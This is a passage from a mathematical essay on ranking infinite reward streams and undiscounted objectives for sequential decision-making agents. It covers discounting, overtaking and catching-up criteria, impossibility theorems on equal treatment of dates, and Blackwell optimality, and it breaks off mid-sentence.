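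Discounting removes the drop by giving distant rewards little weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, two policies that agree for the first 1,000 steps can differ in value by at most 100 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.004. Stopping extremely late is then worth almost nothing, like never stopping, so value is continuous.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their condition on the expected remaining value holds under every policy.

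When the weights are not summable, the condition that the remaining value shrinks to zero is, as stated, too weak to guarantee a best policy. The undiscounted delay problem satisfies the condition but has no best policy. If the agent stops at step t, it earns nothing after that, and if it never stops, it never earns anything, so the remaining value reaches zero under every policy. But it reaches zero at a different time for each policy, and at any given time some policy still has nearly all of its value ahead of it.

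The proof works if there is a single date after which the remaining value is small under every policy. Summable weights ensure this when rewards are bounded. If the agent doesn't discount, the environment has to ensure it, which is a stricter requirement than having every plan's total converge.

Continuity is sufficient for a best plan to exist, but not necessary. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for pressing a button at any time and 0 for never pressing it. As in the delay problem, the value drops from 1 to 0 in the limit of later and later presses, but a best plan still exists because pressing the button immediately earns the maximum. An upward jump doesn't rule out a best plan either. If never stopping had a value of 2 in the delay problem, it would be the best plan.

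The same reasoning applies to objectives that are not sums of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours the simpler ones. They show that an optimal policy still exists for any continuous utility function of the agent's whole history. Their example of an objective that this condition excludes is the undiscounted delay problem, whose utility function is well defined but not continuous.

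Other work on such agents keeps the discounted sum. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) requires discount weights with a finite sum, and its results cover only geometric weights and weights that shrink faster than a geometric sequence. This excludes the power weights that make an agent more farsighted as it ages, even though they also have a finite sum and would guarantee a best policy for bounded rewards.

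### Taking the limit of finite plans

One natural way to plan for an endless future is to find the best plan for T years, let T grow, and see what each year's decision converges to. This produces the worst possible plan in the delay problem, though it works well in other problems.

Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, apply the method to an economy that does not discount. Capital k produces an output of k^α each year, with α between 0 and 1, and the economy divides this between consumption and next year's capital. Consuming c gives a utility of ln c. If n more years will follow the current one, the best share of output to save is

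α(1 − α^n)/(1 − α^(n+1))

With α = 0.3, the economy saves nothing in the last year, 23% of output the year before, 28% the year before that, and close to 30% in all earlier years. The limit plan saves 30% every year. The finite plans differ much from it only in their last few years, when they use up the remaining capital. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) also allows discounting by a factor γ, which makes the share αγ, or 27% at γ = 0.9.

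A longer horizon reduces consumption today in both the growth model and the cake problem. In the growth model, consumption falls from 100% of output to 77%, then 72%, but never below 70%, because each additional unit of capital produces less than the last. In the cake problem, the first slice shrinks from the whole cake to a half, then a third, and approaches nothing as the horizon grows, because it is always worth saving some cake for one more day.

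Cai and Nitta propose a general test for the limit plan. For each horizon T, the test measures how far the limit plan's total after T years falls short of the best T-year plan's total. If this shortfall, as a share of the best total, approaches zero as T grows, they conclude that no other plan overtakes the limit plan. The first version of the test also requires the best total to approach infinity.

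The delay problem fails this test. The best plan for horizon T earns almost 1 and the limit plan earns 0, so the shortfall is 100% at every horizon. The cake problem fails in the same way, since the best plan earns √T and the limit plan earns 0.

However, this depends on how one treats resources left over at the horizon. In their discrete-time papers, Cai and Nitta credit every plan with consuming all its remaining stock at date T. The same treatment of the delay problem would credit the agent that never stops with stopping at T, for every T. Its shortfall would be zero, so the worst plan would pass. *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) drops this credit. Its example is finding the shortest route from a point to a straight line. The best route is the same for every horizon, so the limit plan has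 no shortfall.

Even without the credit, a bad plan can pass the test. Suppose each day gives the cake eater 1 + √c instead of √c. The best total over T days is T + √T, while the limit plan, which is still to eat nothing, gives T. The shortfall is 9% of the best total after 100 days and 1% after 10,000. This percentage approaches zero, so the limit plan passes. But an agent that eats the whole cake on the first day stays ahead of the limit plan by 1 forever.

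The test fails because it uses ratios, so it misses a permanent lead of 1, which becomes a negligible share of two totals that both grow without limit. A safer test would require the limit plan's shortfall from the best T-year plan to approach zero as T grows. No rival can beat the best T-year plan over T years, so no rival could then keep a fixed lead over the limit plan. Cai and Nitta prove that their growth model meets this stricter test with discounting. Without discounting, they find that the shortfall in utility approaches a positive constant, so showing that nothing overtakes the plan of saving 30% takes some further argument.

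### Settling for a near-best plan

An obvious reply to the delay problem is that an agent doesn't need the best plan. If it stops at step 98, it gets 0.99, which is within 0.01 of any reward it could have got. For any tolerance ε greater than zero, it can stop once t + 2 reaches 1/ε and lose at most ε. If it always holds out for a better plan, it never stops and gets nothing.

This works well in the delay problem, but it leaves open how large ε should be. A smaller ε always gives a higher score, so any reason to prefer 0.01 to 0.001 has to come from something the objective leaves out, such as a penalty for waiting. If each step subtracts 0.0001 from the score, the best plan is to stop at step 98, and if the penalty is a tenth of that, the best plan is to stop at step 314. The best stopping step therefore depends heavily on a penalty that may be too small to measure, although the agent's net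 score changes by only about 0.01. Whoever picks the tolerance also has to make sure that the agent sticks to it, because an agent that reconsiders at step 98 will find that waiting longer still raises its score.

The cake problem has no near-best plans. Its totals have no finite upper limit, so a plan worth 10 is no closer to one than a plan worth 1. Comparing running totals doesn't help either, because for any plan and any margin, some other plan ends up ahead by at least that margin. For example, if a plan's slices are proportional to 1/t², evening out the first 100 gives a new plan that leads by about 5.9 from day 100 onwards. Evening out the first 10,000 gives an eventual lead of about 92. The agent could still aim for a fixed total, such as 10, by eating 100 equal slices, but any such target is as arbitrary as an end date.

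Lattimore and Hutter distinguish the two cases in a similar way. They expect that if the agent had infinitely many actions, some of their results would still hold, with a small error, for near-best policies instead of best ones. They note that without their condition on the remaining value, even near-best policies may not exist.

When near-best plans exist, they may be very different from each other. In the delay problem, stopping at step 98 and stopping at step 998 are both within 0.01 of the upper limit. For the first 998 steps, an agent that will never stop behaves exactly like one that will stop at step 998, so watching an agent for that long would not reveal whether it would collect 0.999 or nothing.

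## Ranking plans whose totals are all infinite

Settling for a near-best plan doesn't help when every plan has an infinite total. In *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, Vallentyne (1994) considers a future in which every available action produces finite utility at each time but infinite utility overall. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total utility, then seems to permit all of them, forbid all of them or not determine which are permissible. Yet some infinite totals are easy to compare. Suppose one person reads every book in an endless numbered series, at two a day, while another reads only the even-numbered books, at one a day. Both read infinitely many books, but the first reads all the books the second does and the odd-numbered ones too.

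### Subtracting before taking the limit

The two mail robots are just as easy to compare if we subtract one running total from the other before taking the limit. For two reward streams a and b, the lead of a after n steps is

L_n = V_n(a) − V_n(b)

where V_n is the running total of the first n rewards. The lead is finite at every step even if both totals grow without limit. Ramsey's shortfall from Bliss was an early use of this idea, with Bliss as the second stream.

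Under the overtaking criterion, plan a is at least as good as plan b if, after some step, a's running total never falls below b's. If b is not at least as good as a, then a is strictly better. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi both published versions of this rule in 1965 to compare economic growth plans. In 1970, William Brock derived it from axioms, one of which requires decisions about endless streams to agree with decisions about their first n steps once n is large enough.

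David Gale's catching-up criterion, from 1967, allows the lead to be slightly negative as long as the deficit shrinks to zero, so for any ε > 0, the lead of a must eventually stay above −ε. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, show where the two rules differ. The stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the same stream delayed by one step, 0, 1/2, 1/4, …, both have a total of 1. The original is ahead by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so it is strictly better under overtaking, but the streams are equally good under catching-up. When totals are finite, catching-up ranks streams by their totals, and overtaking sometimes doesn't. The names are not settled. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, uses "catching-up" for the rule that Jonsson and Voorneveld call overtaking.

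A third rule compares the long-run average, which is the limit of V_n/n. This rule ignores any lead that stays finite, because a finite lead divided by an ever larger number of steps shrinks to zero. The stream 1,000,000, 1, 1, 1, … has the same average as 1, 1, 1, …

Jonsson and Voorneveld's own rule discounts the difference between the streams and then lets the discount factor approach 1. Stream a is at least as good as b if

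lim inf Σ γ^t (a_t − b_t) ≥ 0, as γ approaches 1 from below.

The lim inf is the ordinary limit if the sum settles, and otherwise the lowest level that the sum keeps returning to. Each γ below 1 favours early rewards, but in the limit the rule gives every step the same weight. A theorem that Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 implies that if the average of L_1, L_2, …, L_n settles as n grows, the discounted difference approaches the same number as γ approaches 1. So the limit-discounted rule can usually be applied without discounting, by averaging the lead over all steps, whereas the long-run average divides the latest lead by the number of steps.

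Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that if a is at least as good as b under overtaking, it is also at least as good under catching-up, and that if it is at least as good under catching-up, it is also at least as good under the limit-discounted rule. Moving from one rule to the next in this order can turn a strict ranking into a tie but cannot reverse it.

### Two test pairs

The first pair is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … The lead of the first stream is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is never negative, so it is strictly better under both overtaking and catching-up. (Some versions of overtaking require the lead to stay above a positive margin, and these do not rank the pair.) Both streams have a long-run average of 1/2. The discounted difference is

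1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ)

which approaches 1/2, the average of the lead. The first stream is therefore better by half a unit under the limit-discounted rule.

The second pair is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … Here the lead is 1, −1, 1, −1, …, so neither stream is ever ahead for good, and neither overtaking nor catching-up ranks them. Both averages are 1. The discounted difference is

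1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

This is about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. It is positive for every γ below 1 but approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so the streams tie under the limit-discounted rule.

| Rule | 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 2, 0, … against 0, 2, 0, 2, … |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | first is better | no ranking |
| Catching-up | first is better | no ranking |
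| Long-run average | tie | tie |
| Limit-discounted | first is better, by 1/2 | tie |

Some economists argue that a rule is impatient if it ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, since both streams have a 1 at every other step. Jonsson and Voorneveld reply that calling the streams equal conflicts with one of two widely accepted conditions, strong Pareto and stationarity. Under strong Pareto, a stream is better than another if it is higher at some step and lower at none. Under stationarity, putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.

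To see the conflict, suppose the two streams were equally good. The second is the first with a 0 in front. By stationarity, we can put another 0 in front of both, so 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and therefore as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … But these streams differ only at the first step, where the last one has a 1 instead of a 0, so by strong Pareto the last one is better.

The tie in the second pair has a similar justification. The stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … is 0, 2, 0, 2, … delayed by one step, with a 1 inserted to make up for the delay. Delaying it again and inserting another 1 gives 1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … Compared with the original 0, 2, 0, 2, …, this only moves one unit from the second step to the first, which shouldn't matter if all steps count equally. If the first delay were an improvement, the second would be too, by stationarity, and the final stream would be better than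 the original instead of equal to it. Jonsson and Voorneveld generalise this into a compensation principle, under which inserting the stream's long-run average exactly makes up for a delay of one step.

Overtaking doesn't give this answer, and it also fails to reject offers that look obviously bad. Suppose someone offers an agent c to delay the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … by one step. The running total from refusing minus the running total from accepting alternates between 1 − c and −c. Neither overtaking nor catching-up ranks the two options if c is between 0 and 1, even at c = 0.01. Under the limit-discounted rule, the agent should refuse anything below 1/2.

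Two other rules do rank the second pair strictly, but in opposite directions. A version of overtaking that Nakamura discusses compares running totals only at multiples of some fixed number of steps. At every even step, 0, 2, 0, 2, … is ahead by 1, so it ranks higher, and the streams in the first pair tie. This rule violates stationarity. The other rule, which resembles Blackwell optimality, ranks a stream higher if its discounted total is larger for every γ close enough to 1, so it favors 1, 0, 2, 0, …. But it also ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, …, since 1 is more than γ, so it doesn't treat all dates equally.

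### What equal treatment of dates can mean

The weakest form of equal treatment is finite anonymity, under which swapping pairs of rewards in a stream a finite number of times produces a stream exactly as good as the original. All four rules in the table satisfy this, because a finite number of swaps leaves the running total unchanged from the last swapped position onward.

It may seem arbitrary to stop at finitely many swaps, but allowing all reorderings conflicts with strong Pareto. Consider a stream with a 1 at every even step and a 0 at every odd step, and change the first 0 to a 1:

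0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The second stream is better by strong Pareto. But each stream contains infinitely many 1s and 0s, so we can match the first 1 in one stream with the first 1 in the other, the second with the second and so on, and do the same for the 0s. This uses up every step of both streams, so each is a reordering of the other. If all reorderings are equally good, the two streams are equally good despite the extra 1. In *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (2022), Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber credit Luc Van Liedekerke and Luc Lauwers with an example of this kind from the 1990s.

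A natural response is that an agent's rewards are ordered in time, so reordering infinitely many of them needn't be harmless. As with conditionally convergent sums, an infinite reordering can postpone losses for ever. This response is weaker if the entries are people instead of dates. Asheim and colleagues point out that the people within a generation have no natural order, and that if a policy changes who is born, there is no natural way to match the people in one future with those in another. They therefore keep the requirement that all reorderings rank equally and weaken the Pareto condition.

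This has a serious drawback. Their rule sorts a stream's entries from lowest to highest and counts individual improvements only below the lowest level that the stream keeps returning to. For 1, 0, 1, 0, … that level is 0, so the stream is no better than one that is always 0. The rule would rank the fast mail robot, the slow one and a robot that never delivers anything as equally good, because both mail robots earn 0 at most steps.

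### Pairs that stay unranked

The limit-discounted rule can rank more pairs than overtaking or catching-up, but it still leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose two streams alternate over longer and longer periods, with one yielding 1 while the other yields 0. Counting steps from 1, the first stream yields 1 at step 1, steps 4 to 7, steps 16 to 31 and so on, and the second yields 1 at all other steps. After 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 steps, the first stream's total minus the second's is 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, so neither stays ahead. Neither has a long-run average either, because the share of steps at which each one yields 1 keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The discounted difference also swings between positive and negative as γ approaches 1, by ever larger amounts, so none of the four rules ranks the pair.

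The limit-discounted rule can fail to rank two streams even when the difference between their running totals stays small. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a stream whose running total is 0 from step k! until just before step 2 × k!, for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, and 1 the rest of the time. (k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, so the stretches grow very quickly.) As γ approaches 1, the discounted total keeps moving between 3/4 and 1. The rule can't compare this stream with a single immediate payment of 0.9, because the discounted total keeps crossing 0.9.

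How common such gaps are depends on which streams the agent has to compare. If every reward in two streams is set by a coin toss, the lead is a random walk, which changes sign infinitely often and goes arbitrarily far in both directions. With probability 1, neither stream is then strictly better under any of the four rules. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, claimed that something similar is true of every ranking that satisfies finite anonymity. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title, found a mistake in the proof and gave a counterexample, a ranking that strictly orders almost all pairs. But the original argument still works for measurable rankings, meaning those regular enough for the probability of a strict ranking to be defined, which include all four rules.

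Coin tosses exaggerate the problem because they produce two streams with no systematic difference, while the plans an agent compares usually differ. If one coin gave a reward slightly more often, its stream would eventually stay ahead with probability 1, and all four rules would rank it higher.

### Why no formula ranks everything

A rule that ranks every pair of plans, treats dates equally and responds to every improvement cannot be continuous, represented by a numerical score, or written down explicitly. Results from the past six decades established these limits in that order.

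Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, was looking for the logical basis of discounting. He showed that postulates including continuity, sensitivity and stationarity imply impatience for broad classes of streams. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a later version of the theorem, from 1972. It concerns a complete and transitive ranking of all bounded streams. Complete means that it ranks every pair, allowing ties, and transitive means that if a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. The ranking has to satisfy five conditions:

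- Continuity: if every reward in a stream changes by a small enough amount, the stream's place in the ranking changes only slightly.
- Sensitivity: the first reward makes a difference to the ranking in at least one case.
- Independence: rewards that two streams share don't affect how the rest of them compare. Koopmans required this for the first reward, the first two rewards, and everything after the first.
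- Stationarity: removing the same first reward from two streams, and moving the rest forward a step, doesn't change their ranking.
- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as high at every step is at least as good.

The only rankings that satisfy all five conditions are those that order plans by the sum of some function of each reward, weighted by γ^t, where 0 < γ < 1. None of the conditions explicitly requires impatience, and most look harmless.

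The argument here depends heavily on continuity. A stream that gives a reward of ε at every step overtakes a single reward of 1 after 1/ε steps, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, every reward in the stream approaches 0, so continuity would require a stream of 0s to be at least as good as the single reward, which contradicts strong Pareto. The same sensitivity caused the earlier problem with a worthless plan whose reward someone overestimates by 0.001 per step. Overtaking lacks this kind of continuity, which protects an objective against small errors that recur for ever.

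In 1965 Peter Diamond, who attributed the result to Menahem Yaari, showed that the conflict doesn't depend on stationarity or independence. For streams with values between 0 and 1, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function, even a discontinuous one, can score every stream with a real number and satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

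The proof uses only streams of 0s and 1s. Let q_1, q_2, q_3, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let s(x) be the stream with a 1 at step n if q_n is less than x, and a 0 otherwise. Raising x adds infinitely many 1s and removes none. Let s⁺(x) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. Suppose W is a score with the required properties. By strong Pareto, W(s⁺(x)) is greater than W(s(x)), so there is a gap between the two scores.

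If y is larger than x, the stream s(y) has infinitely many 1s that s(x) lacks, while s⁺(x) has only one. If that extra 1 is at a step where s(y) has a 0, we can swap it with a 0 in s⁺(x) at a step where s(y) has a 1. Finite anonymity ensures that the swap doesn't change the score of s⁺(x). s(y) is then at least as high as the rearranged stream at every step and higher at infinitely many, so W(s(y)) is greater than W(s⁺(x)), and the gap for y lies entirely above the gap for x. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap would have to contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than real numbers between 0 and 1, so W can't exist.

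Overtaking can't be turned into a score either. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no numerical function preserves von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, whichever notion of closeness between streams one adopts. A search that applies overtaking to all possible streams therefore has to compare plans in pairs, rather than give each plan a number and pick the largest.

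A ranking can be complete without giving each stream a score, just as a dictionary orders words without giving them numbers. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete and transitive ranking exists that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. He started with a partial ranking, in which a is better than b if a finite reordering of a is at least as high as b at every step and higher at one. He then used a lemma to extend this to a complete ranking. The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to pick one element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. So Svensson's proof establishes that the ranking exists, but it doesn't show how to compare streams that the partial ranking leaves unranked.

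Zame showed that this is unavoidable. His theorems use only weak Pareto, under which one stream is better than another if it is higher at every step. For streams with values between 0 and 1, no complete, transitive ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity is measurable. It follows that if the axiom of choice is replaced by dependent choice, a weaker axiom that is enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a specific ranking and prove that it has these properties. All of these results still hold after Greinecker and Nielsen's correction.

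Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, using two streams that alternate between blocks of 0s and 1s. The construction starts with any infinite list of periods, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, … Stream A has 1s from the first period on the list until just before the second, from the third until just before the fourth, and so on, and stream B has 1s in the periods between. If a complete ranking puts B above A, it must put A above B once we delete the first period from the list, because the new A is the old B and the new B is the old A without its first block of 1s.

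Lauwers proves that, whether or not B ranks above A for a given list, deleting some of the list's entries can reverse the result. The lists for which B wins therefore form a non-Ramsey set, a collection such that every infinite list has some infinite sublists in the collection and some outside it. The existence of such a set can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory with only dependent choice. The theorem assumes a complete and transitive ranking, finite anonymity and an intermediate Pareto condition, under which a stream is better if it is higher at infinitely many steps and lower at none. Any explicitly described ranking that meets every condition except completeness must therefore leave some turn-taking pairs unranked, so new rules can rank more pairs but never all of them.

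### Accepting gaps

Lauwers concludes in his survey that a usable ranking can have at most two of three properties: completeness, equal treatment and the Pareto condition. He advises starting from a partial ranking and treating its gaps as a consequence of not favouring any generation.

The gaps may not matter if the available plans are comparable. In *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, Asheim and Buchholz (2000) study economies that meet two productivity conditions. First, if an earlier generation is better off than a later one, swapping their consumption leaves something over. Second, the economy can sustain some constant level of consumption for ever without waste. In three common classes of such economies, any efficient plan in which consumption never falls is the unique undiscounted optimum for some utility function. The cake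 problem meets neither condition, because the cake doesn't grow and can't supply a constant slice for ever.

The main objection is that an agent has to act even when its ranking doesn't compare the options. Suppose it holds the first turn-taking stream and will swap its plan for any that isn't ranked worse than its current one. It may swap its stream for the second one, and then swap that for the first stream with one payment removed. Neither swap is ranked as a loss, but by strong Pareto the agent ends up with a worse stream than it started with. To avoid this, it needs a policy for unranked pairs, such as keeping its current plan, and that policy has to come from outside the ranking.

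### Giving up equal treatment

Discounting gives a complete ranking with a simple formula. Koopmans adopted it reluctantly. In the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he started from the view that "mere numbers do not give one generation an edge over another", but found that no utility function can treat generations neutrally and also satisfy the other usual postulates. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, he described the resulting loss to distant generations as "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

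Kenneth Arrow defended discounting on moral grounds. If an investment by the first generation benefits every later one, the undiscounted gain outweighs any finite sacrifice, so treating all generations equally would require the first to give up almost everything it has. Asheim and Buchholz cite calculations in which undiscounted utilitarianism requires the present generation to save around half of national income.

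Asheim and Buchholz reply that a different utility function can remove this burden without discounting. In their two-generation example, the first generation starts with 2, and each unit it saves becomes four for the second. If utility is √c and the second generation's utility counts for half, the best plan is for the first generation to consume 1 and leave 4 for the second. The same plan is best if utility is ln c and both generations count equally, because the logarithm gives less weight than the square root to extra consumption by the rich, and the second generation is richer. But Asheim and Buchholz acknowledge that if the right utility function can justify any efficient, non-decreasing plan, undiscounted utilitarianism as a class rules out very little.

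Lauwers's survey gives an example of what discounting can do. A community can harvest a forest sustainably, which gives every generation 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can harvest lightly and get 0.1 each, after which the next n cut at full capacity and get 1 each, and then the forest is gone and everyone gets 0. With γ as the discount factor and x = γ^n, the plan that destroys the forest has a discounted average of

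0.1 + 0.9x − x²

This reaches 0.3025 at x = 0.45, above 0.25. For every γ above about 0.22, some n brings x close enough to 0.45 that destroying the forest scores higher than the sustainable plan. Greater patience only postpones the destruction, with the best n rising from about 79 at γ = 0.99 to about 798 at γ = 0.999. Under overtaking or the long-run average, the sustainable plan is better than every plan that destroys the forest.

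Koopmans's conditions also do not determine the discount factor, although it can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Lauwers reproduces figures showing that a dollar invested today must return about $16 in 200 years to be worth more than consuming it now if the discount rate is 1.4%, and about $206 if the rate is 2.7%.

### Weakening Pareto and restricting the streams

The remaining option is to require a weaker response to improvements. How much weaker it must be depends on the version of the Pareto condition.

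| Condition | When a must be better than b | Complete ranking with equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | higher at one step or more, never lower | exists, but not explicitly |
| Intermediate Pareto | higher at infinitely many steps, never lower | exists, but not explicitly |
| Weak Pareto | higher at every step | exists, but not explicitly |
| Uniform Pareto | higher at every step by at least some fixed amount | explicit examples exist |

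The table covers streams that can take any value between 0 and 1, and equal treatment means finite anonymity. Nakamura uses uniform Pareto to derive the long-run average from axioms. He considers bounded streams whose average exists, and proves that a complete and transitive ranking of them must go by the average if it satisfies uniform Pareto, finite anonymity, continuity and two further conditions. One is that adding the same amount to the same step of two streams doesn't change their ranking. The other, mean consistency, involves replacing every value after step n with the stream's average over its first n steps. If the modified version of a is at least as good as the modified version of b for every large n, then a must be at least as good as b.

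Ranking by long-run average gives each stream in its domain a numerical score, so it can compare any two of them, but it scores many different streams equally. The stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is positive at every step and has an infinite total, yet its long-run average is 0, the same as a stream of 0s. A mail robot that does nothing for its first million steps and then works at full speed has the same average as one that starts immediately, so an agent that maximises only its average has no reason to start sooner, as long as it does start.

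Jonsson and Voorneveld keep strong Pareto by restricting the streams in another way. They consider pairs whose difference either has a finite total or eventually repeats. For these pairs, the limit-discounted rule is the only ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, the compensation principle and additivity, which means that adding the same stream to both sides doesn't change their ranking. The result covers many practical problems, because a system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier one, and if it has no randomness and a fixed policy, it then repeats the same cycle forever. The result doesn't cover systems that keep growing or whose policy keeps changing.

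Nakamura also extends his axioms to all bounded streams, including those without an average. Many rankings then satisfy the axioms. One compares the lowest level that each stream's running average keeps returning to, and another compares the highest. These levels are 1/3 and 2/3 for both turn-taking streams, so each is worse than a steady 1/2 under the first ranking and better under the second. The axioms give no reason to choose between the two rankings.

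## What happens as discounting is reduced to zero

Discounting gives every bounded reward stream a finite total, so one could try to define an undiscounted objective by letting γ rise towards 1. The totals usually don't converge. For example, a steady reward of 1 has a total of 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit. But the ranking of plans by their totals may stop changing as γ approaches 1.

| Reward stream | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
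|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 once, then nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 at every step | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 once, then 1 at every later step | 101 | 109 | 199 | 1,099 |

The single 10 has a higher discounted total than the steady stream when γ is below 0.9, the same total at 0.9, and a lower one when γ is above 0.9. The total for the stream that starts with 100 is exactly 99 more than the steady stream's whatever γ is, but that difference falls from 98% of the larger total at γ = 0.5 to 9% at γ = 0.999.

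### Gain and bias

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy in a process with finitely many states. Its gain, g, is its average reward per step in the long run. Let d_t be the expected reward at step t minus g. Since a steady reward of g is worth g/(1 − γ), the discounted total splits into two parts:

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + (d_0 + γd_1 + γ²d_2 + …)

Unless the process cycles for ever, the deviations d_t shrink geometrically, so they have a finite sum even without discounting. This sum is the bias, h, and the bracket approaches it as γ approaches 1. Therefore

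V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

The single 10 has a gain of 0 and a bias of 10. The steady stream has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, and the stream that starts with 100 has a gain of 1 and a bias of 99.

An example with chance is a machine that earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 while it is broken. A working machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a broken one recovers with probability 0.4. In the long run it works 80% of the time, so its gain is 0.8 from either starting state. If it starts out working, its expected reward at step t is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5^t, and the deviations 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, … add up to a bias of 0.4. If it starts out broken, the bias is −1.6. Starting broken instead of working therefore reduces expected reward by 2 units over the whole future. At γ = 0.99 the discounted totals are 80.40 and 78.42, close to the 80.4 and 78.4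 calculated from gain and bias alone.

In a process that cycles, the deviations never shrink. For the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the deviations are 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2, …, and their running total alternates between 1/2 and 0. As discounting is reduced to zero, their discounted sum still approaches 1/4, the average of those running totals. By the same reasoning, the bias of 0, 1, 0, 1, … is −1/4.

The vanishing terms also have a regular form. Let i be the interest rate that corresponds to γ, so that γ = 1/(1 + i) and i is close to 1 − γ when γ is close to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give the full series, which in this notation is

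V(γ) = (1 + i)(g/i + h + h_1 i + h_2 i² + …)

where h_1, h_2 and so on are further constants that depend on the policy and the starting state. As i shrinks, each term becomes negligible next to the one before it. To compare two policies at γ close to 1, one can therefore compare their gains, then their biases if the gains are equal, then h_1, and so on. Dewanto and Gallagher leave power and hyperbolic weights out of their analysis partly because those weights don't allow this decomposition.

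### Blackwell optimality and Veinott's ladder

A policy is Blackwell optimal if, from every starting state, it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. By this standard, an agent choosing between the single 10 and the steady stream should take the steady stream, which is worth more at every γ above 0.9. If the stream that starts with 100 is also available, it is the only Blackwell optimal choice. An agent that maximises gain alone could pick either stream, and would forgo 99 if it picked the steady one.

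In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a ladder of criteria that leads from gain to Blackwell optimality. For d = −1, 0, 1, 2, …, a policy is d-discount optimal if, against every rival and from every starting state, the quantity

(the policy's total − the rival's total)/(1 − γ)^d

does not fall below zero in the limit as γ approaches 1. With d = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. With d = 0, a difference in bias counts too. Higher values of d magnify differences that would otherwise vanish.

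| d | What this rung adds | A pair it is the first to separate | Difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | gain | 1 at every step beats 10 once | 1/(1 − γ) − 10 |
| 0 | bias | 100 then 1s beats 1 at every step | 99 |
| 1 | h_1 | 1 now beats 1 at the next step | 1 − γ |
| 2 | h_2 | 1, 0, 1 and then nothing beats 0, 2 and then nothing | (1 − γ)² |

The d = 0 criterion, bias optimality, applies the limit-discounted ranking to policies. Every criterion with a higher d breaks ties by when rewards arrive, so someone who gives up discounting to treat all dates equally has reason to stop at bias optimality.

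There are infinitely many sensitive optimality criteria, each stricter than the last, but only some of them need checking in a process with finitely many states. Veinott showed that in a process with n states, a policy that meets criterion n is Blackwell optimal. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) lowers the sufficient criterion to n − 2. It also proves that if nothing in the process is random and the size of the rewards is fixed, the number of criteria needed grows no faster than the square root of n.

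### Why the ranking settles in finite problems

Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a short proof. The proof covers only stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because a finite discounted problem always has a best policy of this kind.

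The value of a stationary policy in each state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With n states this gives n linear equations in n unknown values. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving such equations, expresses each value as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials. For the single 10 and the steady stream it is

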